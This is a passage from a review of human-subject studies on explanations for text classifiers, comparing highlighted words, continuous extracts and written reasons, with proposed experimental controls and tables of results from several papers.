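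Someone who confidently copied the classifier's label every time would have scored 0 on this task, so most explanations were about as useful as no explanation. On the texts the classifier got wrong, every method scored between −0.25 and −0.55, and people mostly accepted its wrong labels.

### Continuous and scattered extracts

A larger unit may help simply because it is easier to read. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a classifier that receives only a short extract from each text.

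Some extracts were one continuous passage and others were scattered words of the same total length. Crowdworkers saw the extract without the rest of the text and chose a label, with three people judging each of 100 texts per dataset. One dataset contained film reviews. In the other, people judged whether an answer to a question about a passage was true. The table gives the percentage of texts for which the majority chose the true label:

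| Source of the extract | Film reviews, continuous | Film reviews, scattered | Questions, continuous | Questions, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 84 | 65 | 65 | 58 |
| Earlier method by Lei and colleagues | 88 | 84 | 57 | 66 |
| Jain and colleagues' method | 92 | 87 | 69 | 65 |

People found continuous extracts easier to read in every comparison, which supports the case for larger units. The accuracy results are less favourable. Making extracts continuous raised accuracy on film reviews by 19 points for random extracts but by only 5 for those from the new method, a gap that could be due to chance with 100 texts. On the questions, the earlier method did worse with continuous extracts.

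The most instructive result is that people labelled 84% of the random passages correctly. Each passage was 30% of a review, about 220 words on average, and almost any 220 consecutive words of a review show whether the critic liked the film. The passages were chosen without a classifier, so people who labelled them correctly had learned about the review but nothing about a classifier.

### Separating the text from the classifier

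The main confound in studies of larger units is that a highlighted sentence gives the reader more information about the text than a highlighted word does, so people may label better without understanding the classifier any better. The sentence-highlighting study of film reviews and Wikipedia articles is open to this objection because its participants only labelled texts.

Asking people to predict the classifier's output does not remove the problem. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about the classifier assumes that it gave the label the reader would give. If the reader labels a share $a$ of the texts correctly, the classifier labels a share $c$ correctly, and there are two labels and independent mistakes, the reader predicts the output with probability

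$$P=ac+(1-a)(1-c)$$

If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a reader who labels texts with 80% accuracy and uses those labels to predict the classifier's outputs will predict 74% of them correctly. If highlighted sentences raise the reader's own accuracy to 90%, they will predict 82% correctly. The reader improves by understanding the texts better, without learning anything about the classifier.

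The simplest control is to include enough texts that the classifier gets wrong. When $c$ is one half, $P$ is one half for every value of $a$, so participants who read better no longer seem to understand the classifier better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used this balance in an experiment with image classifiers and 242 participants, so that people who relied only on prior knowledge would predict badly. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), which tests explanations made of concepts rather than words, instead chose 20 texts per dataset on which the classifiers were 80% to 90% accurate. A participant who labelled every text correctly and assumed the classifier had too would score 80% to 90% without looking at the explanation.

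Balance is not quite enough, because the texts that a classifier misclassifies may also confuse people. An explanation can also mislead a hurried reader. If a classifier labels a hostile review positive and the explanation highlights its one kind sentence, the reader may think the review is positive and so predict the output by accident. Experimenters should therefore ask readers for both the true label and the classifier's label. An answer is most informative when the reader correctly judges that a review is negative and that the classifier labeled it positive.

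Another check would be to use a sham explanation. Some participants would see sentences that the classifier relied on, while others would see equally long and informative sentences that people had chosen as reasons for the true label. If both groups predict the classifier's mistakes equally well, the first group has learned nothing specific to the classifier. Muscato and colleagues used a related design in a small study of 40 social media posts. They combined right and wrong labels with right and wrong rationales, but their five annotators judged the explanations instead of predicting outputs.

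Experimenters can also remove the explanations before the test. In *Sparks of Explainability*, participants studied explained examples, then predicted the classifier's output on new images without explanations. The explanations can't reveal the content of the new images, so any improvement has to come from what participants learned about the classifier. A similar experiment with text could compare people who studied highlighted words, highlighted clauses, or clauses with the links between them.

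Studies should also measure separately how well people find errors. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) studied explanations that show similar examples, and asked people how correct each prediction seemed. A new way of choosing the examples lowered the average rating of wrong predictions from 2.83 to 2.49 but barely changed that of right predictions (4.35 and 4.33). A single average over all predictions would have obscured this difference.

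### Highlights and written reasons

Recent user studies have tended to test written reasons, and none seems to have varied only the size of the highlighted unit. Written reasons are still relevant because they can describe how two passages are connected, which highlighting cannot do.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared word highlights with written reasons as explanations for labelling online reviews fake or genuine. They interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and justify its labels with the same kinds of clues. For six reviews, 166 people compared these written reasons with LRP highlights on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). On average, they preferred the written reasons for satisfaction (+1.33), understandability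 (+1.31), trust (+1.22) and help with the decision (+1.20).

One of the written reasons described such a link. The reviewer had called the same product a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son, and the explanation gave this contradiction as a sign that the review was fake.

The preference is large, but it does not show that people understood a classifier better. The highlights and the written reasons explained different classifiers. The researchers asked ChatGPT for reasons that would convince shoppers, and did not test whether those reasons were faithful. ChatGPT had also labelled all six reviews correctly, so its reasons could not persuade anyone to accept a wrong label. Ratings of satisfaction, trust, understandability and decision support correlated above 0.9, which suggests that they mostly reflected one overall preference. Some participants asked for short written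 reasons combined with selective highlighting.

A smaller study from 2025, *A Multi-Task Text Classification Pipeline with Natural Language Explanations for Greek Tweets* by Mylonas, Stylianou and colleagues, has a similar limitation. It trained one model to label tweets and another to write a sentence justifying the label. Fifteen people with technical backgrounds rated how convincing the sentences were, giving an average of 7.1 out of 10 for sentiment and 8.2 for offensive language. The second model receives only the tweet and the label, not the classifier's reasons for choosing it. If the label is wrong, the model writes a justification for the wrong label, and a high rating for that sentence could mean that it makes the error harder to find.

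Wrong explanations can do lasting harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites an experiment on recognising architectural styles in which incorrect written explanations made people less accurate, both with the AI's help and when they later worked alone.

### Deciding when to rely on a model

Highlighting has a poor record of helping people rely on classifiers appropriately. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people classified texts with no explanation, with highlighting, or with similar examples. Only the examples improved overall performance. The classifier ignored word order, which should have suited word-level explanations, so missing discourse relations are unlikely to explain why highlighting didn't help.

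Explanations may also add little. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two studies of people working with an AI and estimated how much the explanations could add to what people already knew. For judging sentiment, most kinds added almost nothing. For spotting deceptive texts, where people have less knowledge to rely on, highlighting and examples both had moderate value. Larger units can therefore help more on tasks that readers find difficult.

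The most informative recent experiment on reliance is *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), because half of the AI's verdicts in it were wrong. A language model judged eight claims true or false, using two documents for each, and 208 people decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. One group saw written reasons for the verdict, another saw written reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the documents.

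| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Helpfulness of the explanation, from 1 to 5 | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People found written reasons more helpful than a bare verdict, but the reasons did not significantly change how often they used the model's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. The reasons may have saved some reading, since fewer people in the groups that saw them opened every document.

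Of these explanations, the reasons for uncertainty are the closest to discourse-level. To produce them, the researchers identified passages in the claim and the documents that agreed or conflicted, then had the model describe how those links affected its certainty. Participants used these explanations about as often as the ordinary reasons and found them about as helpful, though some called them contradictory or confusing. The comparison does not isolate the value of the links, because the two kinds of explanation also answered different questions. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, because each group had about 70 people and participants could open the documents with a click.
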